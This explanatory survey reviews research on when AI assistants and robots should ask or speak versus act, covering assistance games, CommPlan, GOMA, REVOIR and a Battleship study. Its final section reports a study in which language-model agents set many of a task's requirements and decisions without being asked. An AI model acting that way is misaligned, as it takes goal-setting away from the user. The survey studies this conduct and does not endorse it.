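### Making the principal's moves expensive

They ran this experiment once with free movement and once with a penalty of 0.4 for every move the principal made. These are the average rewards:

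| | Free moves: pair | Free moves: assistant's share | Costly moves: pair | Costly moves: assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |
| Assistant without memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Assistant with memory | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Assistant that knows the right kind | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The principal does most of the collecting when its moves carry no penalty, but leaves nearly everything to the assistant when they do. In one game that Woodward and colleagues illustrate, a single move by the principal shows the assistant which kind to collect. In another, the principal doesn't move, and the assistant infers the right kind from that. The human in the sandwich-or-soup kitchen also signaled by not acting.

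This is close to a split between communication and action. The split comes from the agents' policies, not the rules, because the two versions differ only in the penalty. When moves are penalized and the assistant already knows the right kind, the principal earns nothing itself, which suggests that it stays still when it has nothing to tell the assistant.

The trained pairs may not be playing optimally, though. They earn 0.3 less than pairs with an informed assistant when moves carry no penalty, and 0.4 less when they do. Part of each gap is probably unavoidable, because the assistant must make its first move before seeing the principal do anything. The rest may come from imperfect learning, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

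### Going to look, and asking

In a second experiment, each agent sees only the squares next to it, and all the objects lie around the edge of the grid. If the assistant set off alone, it would lose sight of the principal. In the illustrated games, it walks with the principal for two or three steps until one of the principal's moves shows which objects to collect, and then collects objects on its own. Those steps are a communication phase only for the assistant, because the principal is already on its way to the objects. The pairs earned 4.7 on average, of which the assistant contributed 1.9.

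In a third experiment, on a small L-shaped grid with a single object, the agents learned to ask and answer questions. The assistant knows the right kind in half of the games, and the principal can't tell which games those are. Each of the principal's moves carries a penalty of 0.1. If informing the assistant took two moves, the average penalty per game would be 0.2 if the principal did so every time, and 0.1 if it did so only on request.

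The trained assistant asks by moving to where the principal can see it. The principal moves until it sees the object, then takes one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. This is the clearest case of communication before action in these experiments, and it arises because the principal, unlike the human in a standard assistance game, can't work out what the assistant believes. Woodward and colleagues used all eight possible tasks in both training and testing, so the experiment shows that asking can develop but not that it carries over to new situations.

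Finally, ten people took the principal's place in a version with images of fruit. Each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a gain of 0.4, compared with a gain of 0.7 for the trained principal. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. When Woodward and colleagues left those games out, people did as well as the trained principal.

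They attribute the errors to habits that the two programs developed together. In the second experiment, for example, the agents in a pair tended to start in the same direction every time, but the direction varied between training runs. The clashing rules in the two-turn kitchen cause the same difficulty.

### Building a house while working out its shape

One move can reveal the whole goal when there are only two kinds of object, but the goals in *AssistanceZero* are far more complicated. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid with 1,100 positions. The person sees a blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, but neither can send messages. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

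There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If they were all equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 bits. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, so one action can carry at most about 14 bits, and a person who used her actions purely as a code would need more than 90 of them to describe the house. Knowing what houses usually look like would reduce that number, but the calculation shows why communicating everything first is unattractive when actions are the only messages.

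The assistant's neural network takes in everything the two players have done and estimates how likely each type of block is at each grid position in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action. The assistant simulates sequences of actions, scores them by their average reward under these estimates, and picks its next action accordingly. It can therefore build the parts it is fairly sure of while still unsure about the rest.

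In *AssistanceZero*'s examples, the person outlines a foundation and the assistant digs it out, or the person starts a roof and the assistant finishes it. In another example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removes the others.

The reward encourages this kind of early action. If the assistant places a block that is right with probability *p*, it immediately earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than doing nothing whenever *p* is above ½. A wrong block loses 1, but removing it later earns that 1 back. The reward leaves out the person's effort in making corrections, and including it would give the assistant more reason to wait.

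*AssistanceZero* compares this assistant with two that learned by imitation. One learned from simulated people building alone, and acts only when it is confident about what the person would do next. The other had further training on the actions of an expert human helper. With a simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
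|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained on the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The first imitator was so cautious that it was nearly useless. But it also learned differently from the best assistant, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of waiting.

An assistant can also be inactive for reasons unrelated to communication. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced an assistant that built none of the house, and the best adjusted version built only 7% of it. *AssistanceZero* attributes this to early training, when most blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to avoid building. An observer might think such an assistant is still listening, but inactivity is a sign of a communication phase only if the assistant later uses what it has seen.

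Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the second imitator, with the assistant trained on the game, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the game-trained assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. Several were impressed by how the game-trained assistant learned from corrections.

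The game has no separate communication phase, and in the examples the assistant learns and builds at the same time. But the three measures in the table don't show when it starts building, so it might still watch for a while first. The simulated person's behaviour was also fixed during training. It came from a program based on 18 building sessions with five people, combined with some planning. The program couldn't learn to place the most revealing blocks first, as the principal in Woodward and colleagues' experiments could. The trained assistant therefore approximates a best response to one kind of builder, and an optimal pair might communicate much more at the start.

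### A robot that turns the table before it speaks

A robot that can talk has to choose between speaking and acting physically. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues studied this choice in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), using an online task where a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The pair first have to turn the table so that one of them faces the door. They earn a reward of 20 if the robot faces it, because its sensors can then detect the exit, and 15 if the person does, but the experimenters made the worse arrangement look closer. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

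In this study, the robot already knows which arrangement is better but doesn't know how easily it can persuade the person. It separately estimates how likely she is to give way when it rotates the table against her and how likely she is to obey a spoken command. Because the robot already knows the goal, the study bears only indirectly on when an assistant should ask what someone wants.

Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Reaching the better arrangement two steps late earns 20 × 0.81 = 16.2, which is more than 15, but reaching it three steps late earns only 14.6. Even if the person is certain to give way eventually, the robot should spend at most two extra steps persuading her.

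In the simulated runs, the robot starts by turning the table in the direction it prefers. If the person goes along, the robot never needs to speak. If she resists, it tells her which way to turn, and if she ignores that too, it switches to her direction. Starting with an action makes sense because the table moves immediately if she turns the same way, while a command uses up a step without moving the table.

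Nikolaidis and colleagues tested three versions of the robot with 151 people. When it could only turn the table, 60% of participants switched to the better arrangement. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, but the difference was not significant. When it could give commands, all of them switched, significantly more than in either other group. Commands didn't reduce people's trust in the robot, but some participants doubted its claim to know best. When the robot left out "I think", 90% switched, but this increase was not significant either.

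In the journal version of the paper (2018), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues had the robot give a more specific explanation, that it needed to see the door with its forward-facing camera. This made people significantly more likely to switch, so what the robot says can matter as well as whether it speaks. But the experiments varied which kinds of message the robot could use, not when it used them, so they don't show whether a command on the first step would have worked better than turning the table first.

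### Speaking to avoid a collision

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents CommPlan, a planner for a robot that works beside a person in a kitchen. The person makes four sandwiches while the robot fills four cups with juice. Both know the whole task, but they can't use the same spot at once, and the robot doesn't know where the person will go next. It can ask her where she is going, tell her its own plans or ask her to use a particular spot. The gift-box robot faced a similar problem but could only watch.

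The robot becomes uncertain again each time the person chooses a new destination, so one answer at the start can't permanently resolve its uncertainty, as it could if the hidden quantity were a fixed θ.

CommPlan chooses among 13 movements and messages every 0.3 seconds. It compares their effects on the task, including the chance that a message will change what the person does. The penalty for a message depends on how recently the robot last spoke. If that was *t* seconds ago, the penalty is

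15^(1 − *t*/3)

for the first three seconds, and 1 after that. Speaking again after one second therefore costs about 6.1. If the robot hasn't spoken recently, three messages one second apart cost 1 + 6.1 + 6.1 = 13.2 in total, while three messages at least three seconds apart cost 3. The designers chose this formula to discourage interruptions, but it also discourages the robot from saying everything at the start. If the robot spreads out its messages, that is partly a result of their choice.

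Fifteen people worked with CommPlan, with a silent robot and with one that followed handwritten rules for speaking. One rule, for instance, had it ask whenever no destination had a probability of at least 0.35. The averages were:

| Robot | Task reward | Seconds taken | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Handwritten rules | −312.2 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

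CommPlan's reward was significantly higher than that of the other two, but the differences in time were not significant. In a recorded example, a robot using CommPlan starts by asking the person to make her next sandwich at a particular spot, because it predicts that their paths will cross. It doesn't repeat the request once she has gone there, and it later stays silent when it can predict her destination with confidence. It also makes mistakes, such as announcing the same plan twice while filling one of the cups.

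Unhelkar and colleagues take the poor result for the handwritten rules as evidence that a robot has to use its messages purposefully, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The rule-following robot chose its movements without considering the effects of its messages, while CommPlan planned both together. The two robots could also choose different messages at the same moment.

### Speaking when it would change someone's plan

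CommPlan assumes that both partners can see the state of the task. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, consider partners who each see only part of it. Their assistant can share a fact or ask for one. To decide whether to share a fact, it predicts the person's plan with and without that fact and calculates

*D*(plan with the fact ‖ plan without it) − *C*.

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and *C* is the cost of a message. To score a question, the assistant does the same calculation with its own plan. It sends the message with the highest score if that score is positive, and otherwise stays silent. It also chooses a physical action on every step, so it can talk without stopping work.

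This rule ignores facts that wouldn't change anyone's plan, which a rule based on entropy alone might not. But it doesn't measure how much a change of plan is worth. Suppose the person needs a fork and is equally likely to look first in either of two cupboards. Telling her the right one raises the probability that she looks there first from ½ to 1, so the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The assistant gives the message the same score whether looking in the wrong cupboard would waste one step or twenty, even though the message saves half a step on average in the first case and ten steps in the second.

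Ying and colleagues first tested the rule in a cooking game with a simulated human. Both partners know the recipe, but they work in separate rooms and can't see each other's progress. They have to coordinate because finished food gets cold. The score counted steps, messages and a penalty for cold food, so lower was better. It averaged 58.1 with GOMA, 65.1 with no communication, and 72.0 with an assistant that reported every finished part and regularly asked for updates.

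The second test is closer to an assistance game. In a simulated home, the assistant has to infer which household task the person wants done, and each may know where to find objects the other needs. In one example, the assistant infers from the person's initial request that she needs two plates and two forks. When it later sees her open the fridge, it tells her that the plates are on the coffee table. Information about the goal comes mainly at the start, and information about the house comes during the work. If the assistant already knew where the plates were when she made her request, telling her then would have saved her the trip to the fridge.

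A simulated human finished about 56% faster with GOMA than alone. Twelve real participants also worked fastest with GOMA and rated it highest. An assistant that mentioned objects regardless of the goal helped them no more than a silent one, because they stopped paying attention to it. Irrelevant early messages may therefore make later ones less effective, which a fixed penalty per message doesn't account for.

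None of the assistants in this comparison sent GOMA's messages at a different time, so the experiment can't show whether sending them all before starting work would have been better. Gulati and colleagues' experiment with language models varied only the timing, but its agents couldn't choose when to ask.

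## How well do language-model assistants choose between asking and acting?

Gulati and colleagues decided in advance when their language-model agents would receive the missing information. An assistant in ordinary use must decide for itself whether to ask about an ambiguous request, and it has no complete list of possible goals or questions to plan with.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model write short lists of both. Their assistant, REVOIR, plays what they call a conversational assistance game. The state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far, and the hidden goal θ is a description in words of what the user means. The user speaks first, with a request, and the two then take turns. Their shared reward is a score for how well the final outcome fits θ, minus a penalty for the messages. In one version of the game, the assistant's answer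 ends the conversation. In the other, the user can correct the answer, and the conversation ends when she accepts one.

### How REVOIR weighs a question against an answer

When REVOIR answers factual questions, it goes through these steps on every turn:

1. It writes five guesses at what the user means and rates each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing the ratings by their total gives each guess a weight, and the weights serve as the belief.
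2. It drafts an answer and rates the draft against each guess.
3. It writes five possible questions. For each one, it predicts how the user would reply under each guess, revises the weights, and drafts and rates a new answer.
4. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of answering immediately.

The two values are

*V*_act(*b*) = E[*G*(*a*; θ)] − *C*(*a*) + (1 − *w*) · E[*G*(*a*′; θ) − *C*(*a*′) − *C*(correction)],

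*V*_ask(*b*) = E[*V*_act(*b*′)] − *C*(question) − *C*(reply).

Here *G* is the rating of an answer and *C* is the cost of a message. The assistant would answer *a* now and *a*′ after a correction, and *b*′ is its belief after the user replies to a question. The weight of the most likely guess is *w*, so 1 − *w* roughly estimates the chance that the user will correct the answer. If an answer ends the conversation, the part of the first formula that begins with (1 − *w*) drops out.

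Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose also that REVOIR considers only these two films, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that there is no penalty for sending messages. The draft answer "Edmund Gwenn" rates 0.9 if she means the 1947 film and 0.1 if she means the remake, so its expected rating is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If REVOIR asks which film she means, its next answer will rate 0.9 either way. If answering now would end the conversation, REVOIR should therefore ask first.

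If she can correct a wrong answer, the estimated value of answering rises by 0.4 × 0.9, to 0.94. This is more than the 0.9 for asking, so REVOIR answers. The true value of answering is also 0.9, because she gets a good answer in the end whichever film she means. The estimate is 0.04 too high because it still counts the wrong answer's rating in the cases where she rejects that answer. Answering first is still sensible here because she has to write a correction only 40% of the time, while a question needs a reply every time.

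### Ambiguous questions with one final answer

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a reference answer for each possible meaning. The test set contained 380 meanings of 200 questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini played a user with one meaning in mind and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, and in the version with corrections, the user could make up to five.

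They compared REVOIR with several other ways of using the same language model:

- ReAct, a common prompting method, has the model write a sentence of reasoning and then either ask or answer. It doesn't calculate the value of either.
- The voting method collects up to 20 ReAct responses, lets them vote on whether to ask or answer, and picks the best response from the winning side.
- The entropy rule uses REVOIR's weighted guesses, but asks until the weights are concentrated enough.
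- REIGN is a version of REVOIR that values a question by how much uncertainty it removes.

REVOIR and REIGN both take account of the length of messages. A message is free up to a word limit, and its cost then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. The limits in the table are for the assistant's messages, and the user's are half as long. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the experiment:

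| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Correctness | Questions + corrections, if the user may correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Vote of 20 responses | 5.63 | 0.564 | 6.45 + 0.73 | 0.552 |
| Entropy rule | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, 100 words | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
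| REIGN, 300 words | 8.18 | 0.529 | 7.77 + 1.48 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, 100 words | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 300 words | 5.18 | 0.550 | 2.40 + 1.23 | 0.569 |

When the answer is final, REVOIR's main advantage over ReAct is that it needs fewer questions. With the 100-word limit, it scores about the same as ReAct after asking half as many questions. The vote of 20 responses scores higher than REVOIR at any limit, but it processes about 74,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per conversation, compared with at most 21,500 for REVOIR and 2,600 for ReAct alone.

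All the differences are small, partly because the scale leaves little room for larger ones. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed the same model the reference answer and had it reply in its own words, it scored only 0.619, so knowing exactly what the user meant would probably not have raised its score much above that.

Whether REVOIR's questions are worthwhile depends on how much a user minds answering them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for each question and choose the best settings for each method afterwards. When the penalty is above 0.008, REVOIR does best among the methods that can ask. But with the 100-word limit, its 1.94 questions raise correctness by only 0.042 compared with answering immediately, so if the penalty is above about 0.022, the user would be better off with an assistant that never asks. REVOIR itself applies no penalty to questions within the word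 limit, however many it has already asked.

### What changes when the user can correct the answer

With the 300-word limit, letting the user correct answers cuts REVOIR's questions from 5.18 to 2.40. The user makes 1.23 corrections on average, so the total number of clarifications falls to 3.63. ReAct asks more questions when corrections are allowed, even though it is told in its prompt that it can answer sooner and rely on them. Under the entropy rule, the total triples because the rule doesn't account for what the assistant could learn from a correction.

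Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that REVOIR is the only method that needs fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, when corrections are possible. This holds for six of the seven word limits they tried. At the lowest limit, REVOIR asks about half as many questions, but the corrections raise the total from 1.94 to 2.24. The totals also count a correction the same as an answer to a question, although to make a correction the user must first read a wrong response and notice the problem.

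Real users might correct the assistant less often than the simulated user did. Nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In several of the other 10 rejections, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user might have accepted it without ever learning that it was wrong. An assistant that relies on corrections is most vulnerable to this kind of error.

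REVOIR predicts the user's replies with its own prompts and often a different language model from the one playing the user, so its predictions can be wrong. To make these predictions less accurate, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user give unhelpful replies, such as "I don't remember exactly," to a fifth of the assistant's requests. With a final answer, REVOIR still had the highest correctness on both Llama models they tried. This is evidence that REVOIR can cope with inattention, but people also differ from simulated users in other ways.

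### More reasoning, fewer questions

The experiment also included Llama 3.1 70B and three newer models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct final answers than any version of ReAct. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the entropy rule gave nearly as many correct answers as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

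Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps a model notice when it should ask. They ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it responds. Above the low setting, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and correctness improved only slightly and unevenly. REVOIR ran with reasoning switched off. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer instead of considering whether a question would help. They found similar trends in the other two newer models. But all three are small members of their model families, so the finding may not apply to the strongest models now available.

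Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely asked questions under any method. When the user could correct it, it almost stopped asking except under REIGN, so ordinary prompting can also lead a model to rely on corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that such differences come from how each developer trained its model.

With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering immediately than with any of the methods that could ask. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. Such lists scored well because the grading didn't penalise answers for length or for covering meanings the user didn't intend. Some users would prefer a list like this to a clarifying question, but others would find it tiresome.

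### Training an assistant to respond to the price of a question

An assistant can learn to choose among guessing, asking and covering several meanings if it knows how much the user minds questions and long answers. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, state both prices in the prompt. The reward for a conversation is

accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer),

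where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the wording of the user's final answer matches the reference. The assistant can ask at most one question.

Suppose a guess would score 40, and either asking or covering two meanings would raise the score to 55 before penalties. Asking subtracts α points, and covering both meanings adds ten words, which subtract β points each. If α is 2 and β is 5, the penalty is 2 for asking and 50 for the extra words, so the assistant should ask. If α is 20 and β is 0.7, the penalties are 20 and 7, so it should cover both meanings. If α is 20 and β is 5, both penalties exceed the 15-point gain, so it should guess.

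Berant and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, by having it talk to a copy of itself that played the user. They generated many conversations about each question under different pairs of penalties. For each pair, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the question's possible meanings, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging keeps lucky guesses from looking like good decisions. They repeated the process three times.

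The table gives the share of conversations on AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, in which each assistant asked a question. The two Gemini models received the prices in their prompts but had no special training.

| | Questions are free | A question costs 2 | A question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

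Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked fewer, but it answered for several possible meanings in well over half of its conversations, even when the penalty for words was high. Both models had more knowledge than the trained assistant and answered the ambiguous questions more accurately, but after penalties they scored −15.4 and −19.9 on average, compared with 6.6 for the trained assistant.

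The trained assistant also responded sensibly to penalties between those used in training, but its choices in individual conversations were less reliable than its averages suggest. When the penalty for asking a clarifying question rose from 0 to 20, the best decision about whether to ask changed for some of the users' questions. The assistant made the right change in 45% of those cases, and 49% of the changes it made were right. On a second set of users' questions, about financial documents, the figures were 62% and 58%. An assistant can therefore ask less often as the penalty rises but stop asking in conversations where it should still ask.

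Asking did not always help, even when questions carried no penalty. On unambiguous trivia questions, untrained Gemma's accuracy was 35.6 when it always answered directly and 31.9 when it always asked first. An irrelevant reply would not make an ideal reasoner less accurate, but it may distract a language model. On the ambiguous financial questions, asking first raised accuracy from 52.3 to 62.7. An assistant therefore has to recognise which requests are ambiguous, even if its user is happy to answer questions.

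The method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither training nor tuned thresholds. Like REVOIR, it estimates the benefit of a question during the conversation and compares it with the effort the question requires from the user. Berant and colleagues tried a looser version of this idea, in which untrained Gemma wrote an estimate of the reward for each option before choosing. On ambiguous trivia questions, its average reward was −20.1, compared with −34.5 when it chose without writing anything and 1.3 when it always answered directly. Telling a small model to compare values was not enough to make it compare them well. REVOIR may do better partly because it divides the work into many separate predictions and uses ordinary arithmetic for the final comparison.

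Berant and colleagues assume that someone supplies the prices, and leave it to future work to infer them from what users do.

### Asking everything before making a plan

Unlike trivia questions, many requests require a series of actions. REVOIR's second test was ADAPT, a text-based simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. The assistant must do cooking tasks, such as making an omelette for breakfast, for a simulated user with hidden preferences. She might want non-dairy milk, for example, or her drink served first. The score is the percentage of her preferences that the result satisfies.

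REVOIR had to ask all its questions before committing to a plan, while the methods it was compared with could ask at any point during the task. All of them used Llama 3.1 70B.

Without any examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, about as many as an assistant that always asked, with about one eleventh as many questions. With examples in its prompt, it satisfied 56.0%, about 6 percentage points more than the assistant that always asked. The best earlier method, trained to ask useful questions in this household, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

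REVOIR did slightly better, at 58.8%, with users whose preferences were among the examples in its prompt, but the result for new users is a better guide to its performance with strangers. The improvement from 49.5% to 56.0% suggests that much of its lead over the assistant that always asked came from information about what other people tend to want.

Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1, so REVOIR stopped asking mainly because it predicted that further answers would not improve the plan. A rule based on the penalty alone would have allowed far more questions.

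Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard the ban on later questions as a handicap for REVOIR, though in theory it should be a small one here. Asking carried almost no penalty and the user's preferences didn't change, so the assistant had little reason to delay a question unless it found something unexpected in the kitchen. The experiment can't show how much the ban hurt performance, because no version of REVOIR could ask later. It does show that an assistant can do well when all communication must come before action.

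The ban reflects a limit of the method. REVOIR can't yet compare asking now with doing part of the task and asking afterwards. It also looks only one step ahead and doesn't handle tasks in which the user acts on the world. In both experiments, language models or programs took the place of users. The nine readers judged finished conversations, and nobody has yet reported how REVOIR performs with real users making their own requests.

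### Mixing questions and actions in Battleship

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) adapted the board game Battleship for two partners. The captain has to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid, and the spotter, who sees the whole grid, answers the captain's questions with yes or no. The captain may ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots, in any order. As in an assistance game, one partner has information that the other needs in order to act, although here it is a layout of ships instead of a preference.

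Questions don't count as shots, but a captain still has two reasons to save some of the 15 until after firing begins. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the questions can't reveal the whole layout, and the captain has to use them where they help most. Each shot also reveals what is on a square, which can make a later question more useful. For example, asking whether a ship runs across or down helps more after a hit has shown where the ship is.

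Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. The pairs who asked more questions tended to aim better. Some alternated between questions and shots, while others asked a run of questions before firing. On average, people asked about eight questions a game, several early and some later. GPT-5, the strongest language model that Grand and colleagues tested as captain, did the same. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, asked 14 or 15, and Llama 4 Scout tended to use them all at the start.

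Talking first was therefore a sign of weak play in this game. People also played imperfectly, since they left about seven free questions unused.

Grand and colleagues then gave the models explicit calculations to help them. A program generates many layouts that fit everything the captain has learned so far, and uses them in three ways:

- It picks the most informative of several questions that the model proposes.
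- It fires at the square that contains a ship in the largest share of the layouts.
- It decides between asking and firing by looking one step ahead.

To choose between asking and shooting, the captain compares its best chance of a hit now with 0.95 times the best chance it expects to have after an answer. With a 40% chance now, it asks only if it expects the answer to raise that chance above about 42%. This rule made the weaker models spread their questions through the game.

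The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of ship squares the captain hits with the share of shots that hit. With all three calculations, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. GPT-5 scored 0.716 without them. When compared on the same boards, Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%, and it beat GPT-5 in 67% of games at about 1% of the cost.

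Better questions contributed little to these gains on their own. Choosing the most informative question nearly eliminated questions whose answers the captain could already have worked out, which had made up 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. But it raised the models' targeting scores by only 0.02 to 0.03, because they still made poor use of the answers. Calculating where to fire helped more reliably. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”*, Robert Hawkins, a Stanford linguist who did not work on the study, says he thinks the bottleneck for such agents includes the reasoning needed to make the most of an answer, as well as the choice of question.

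Any rule that compares asking with acting should account for how well the assistant uses replies. An assistant that uses them badly should ask less, and it will ask too much if it assumes it will use them perfectly.

GPT-5 gained little from the calculated questions and shots, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something similar internally. Because of the expense, they did not test the ask-or-fire rule on GPT-5. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so the study is weak evidence about whether the newest ones would benefit. The calculations also depend on a program that generates possibilities, which is easy to write for Battleship layouts but harder for what a person might want from an assistant. REVOIR's five written guesses are a much rougher substitute for such a program.

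### Requiring a message before every tool call

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in two versions of CoGym, a simulated workplace in which an assistant and a user work on a shared task. The assistant can send messages or call tools, for instance to search for information or edit a document. In one version it could choose freely between messages and tool calls, while in the other it had to send a message before any tool call. The agents had no rule for calculating when to speak.

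The tasks were to write a related-work section for a research paper, plan a trip and analyse a table of data. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro took both roles, in every combination, across 288 runs.

Kim and colleagues wanted to know who decided what the result should be like. They divided each goal into requirements, the smallest conditions that can be checked separately, such as "the itinerary includes a rest stop after lunch." Another language model then read the conversation and identified who had introduced each requirement.

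| | Free to choose | Message required before a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that came from the assistant | 24.5% | 42.9% |
| Average number of turns | 13.7 | 17.0 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The assistants also sent messages when they were free to choose, but usually after using a tool, and 70.8% of the time they were reporting what they had done. When they had to speak first, they more often described a plan or proposed a next step.

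The rule therefore produced more communication before action, but in these runs the assistant supplied part of the goal as well as finding out what the user wanted. In a standard assistance game, the human knows the whole goal from the start. A user who reads a plan may agree to details she had never considered, which the assistant then treats as requirements. She may welcome this, but it differs from learning a preference she already had.

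The effect was even stronger when the user was vague. In a separate set of runs, Kim and colleagues encouraged the simulated user to give only broad hints, and the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. For example, when a user hinted that two topics might be relevant to a paper, the assistant then decided that the section should be one continuous narrative without subheadings.

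Across sessions, the correlation between the quality of the work and the number of requirements was almost exactly zero. This is only indirect evidence about the message rule, because it doesn't compare quality between the two versions. It also leaves out the travel task, which had no separate measure of quality.

The final results met 75.1% of the assistants' own requirements and 62.7% of the users'. The assistants carried out about a third of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. Among the rest, the rate was 61.5%, about the same as for the users' requirements, so the gap is not clear evidence that letting the assistant set more of the goal helps.

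Kim and colleagues also had ten people plan trips with a language model and then look at an analysis of who had contributed what. Nine noticed things about the collaboration that they had missed at the time. One was surprised by how many decisions the model had made without being told to. The participants had read the model's messages as they worked, so a message before an action does not guarantee that the user notices what she is agreeing to.
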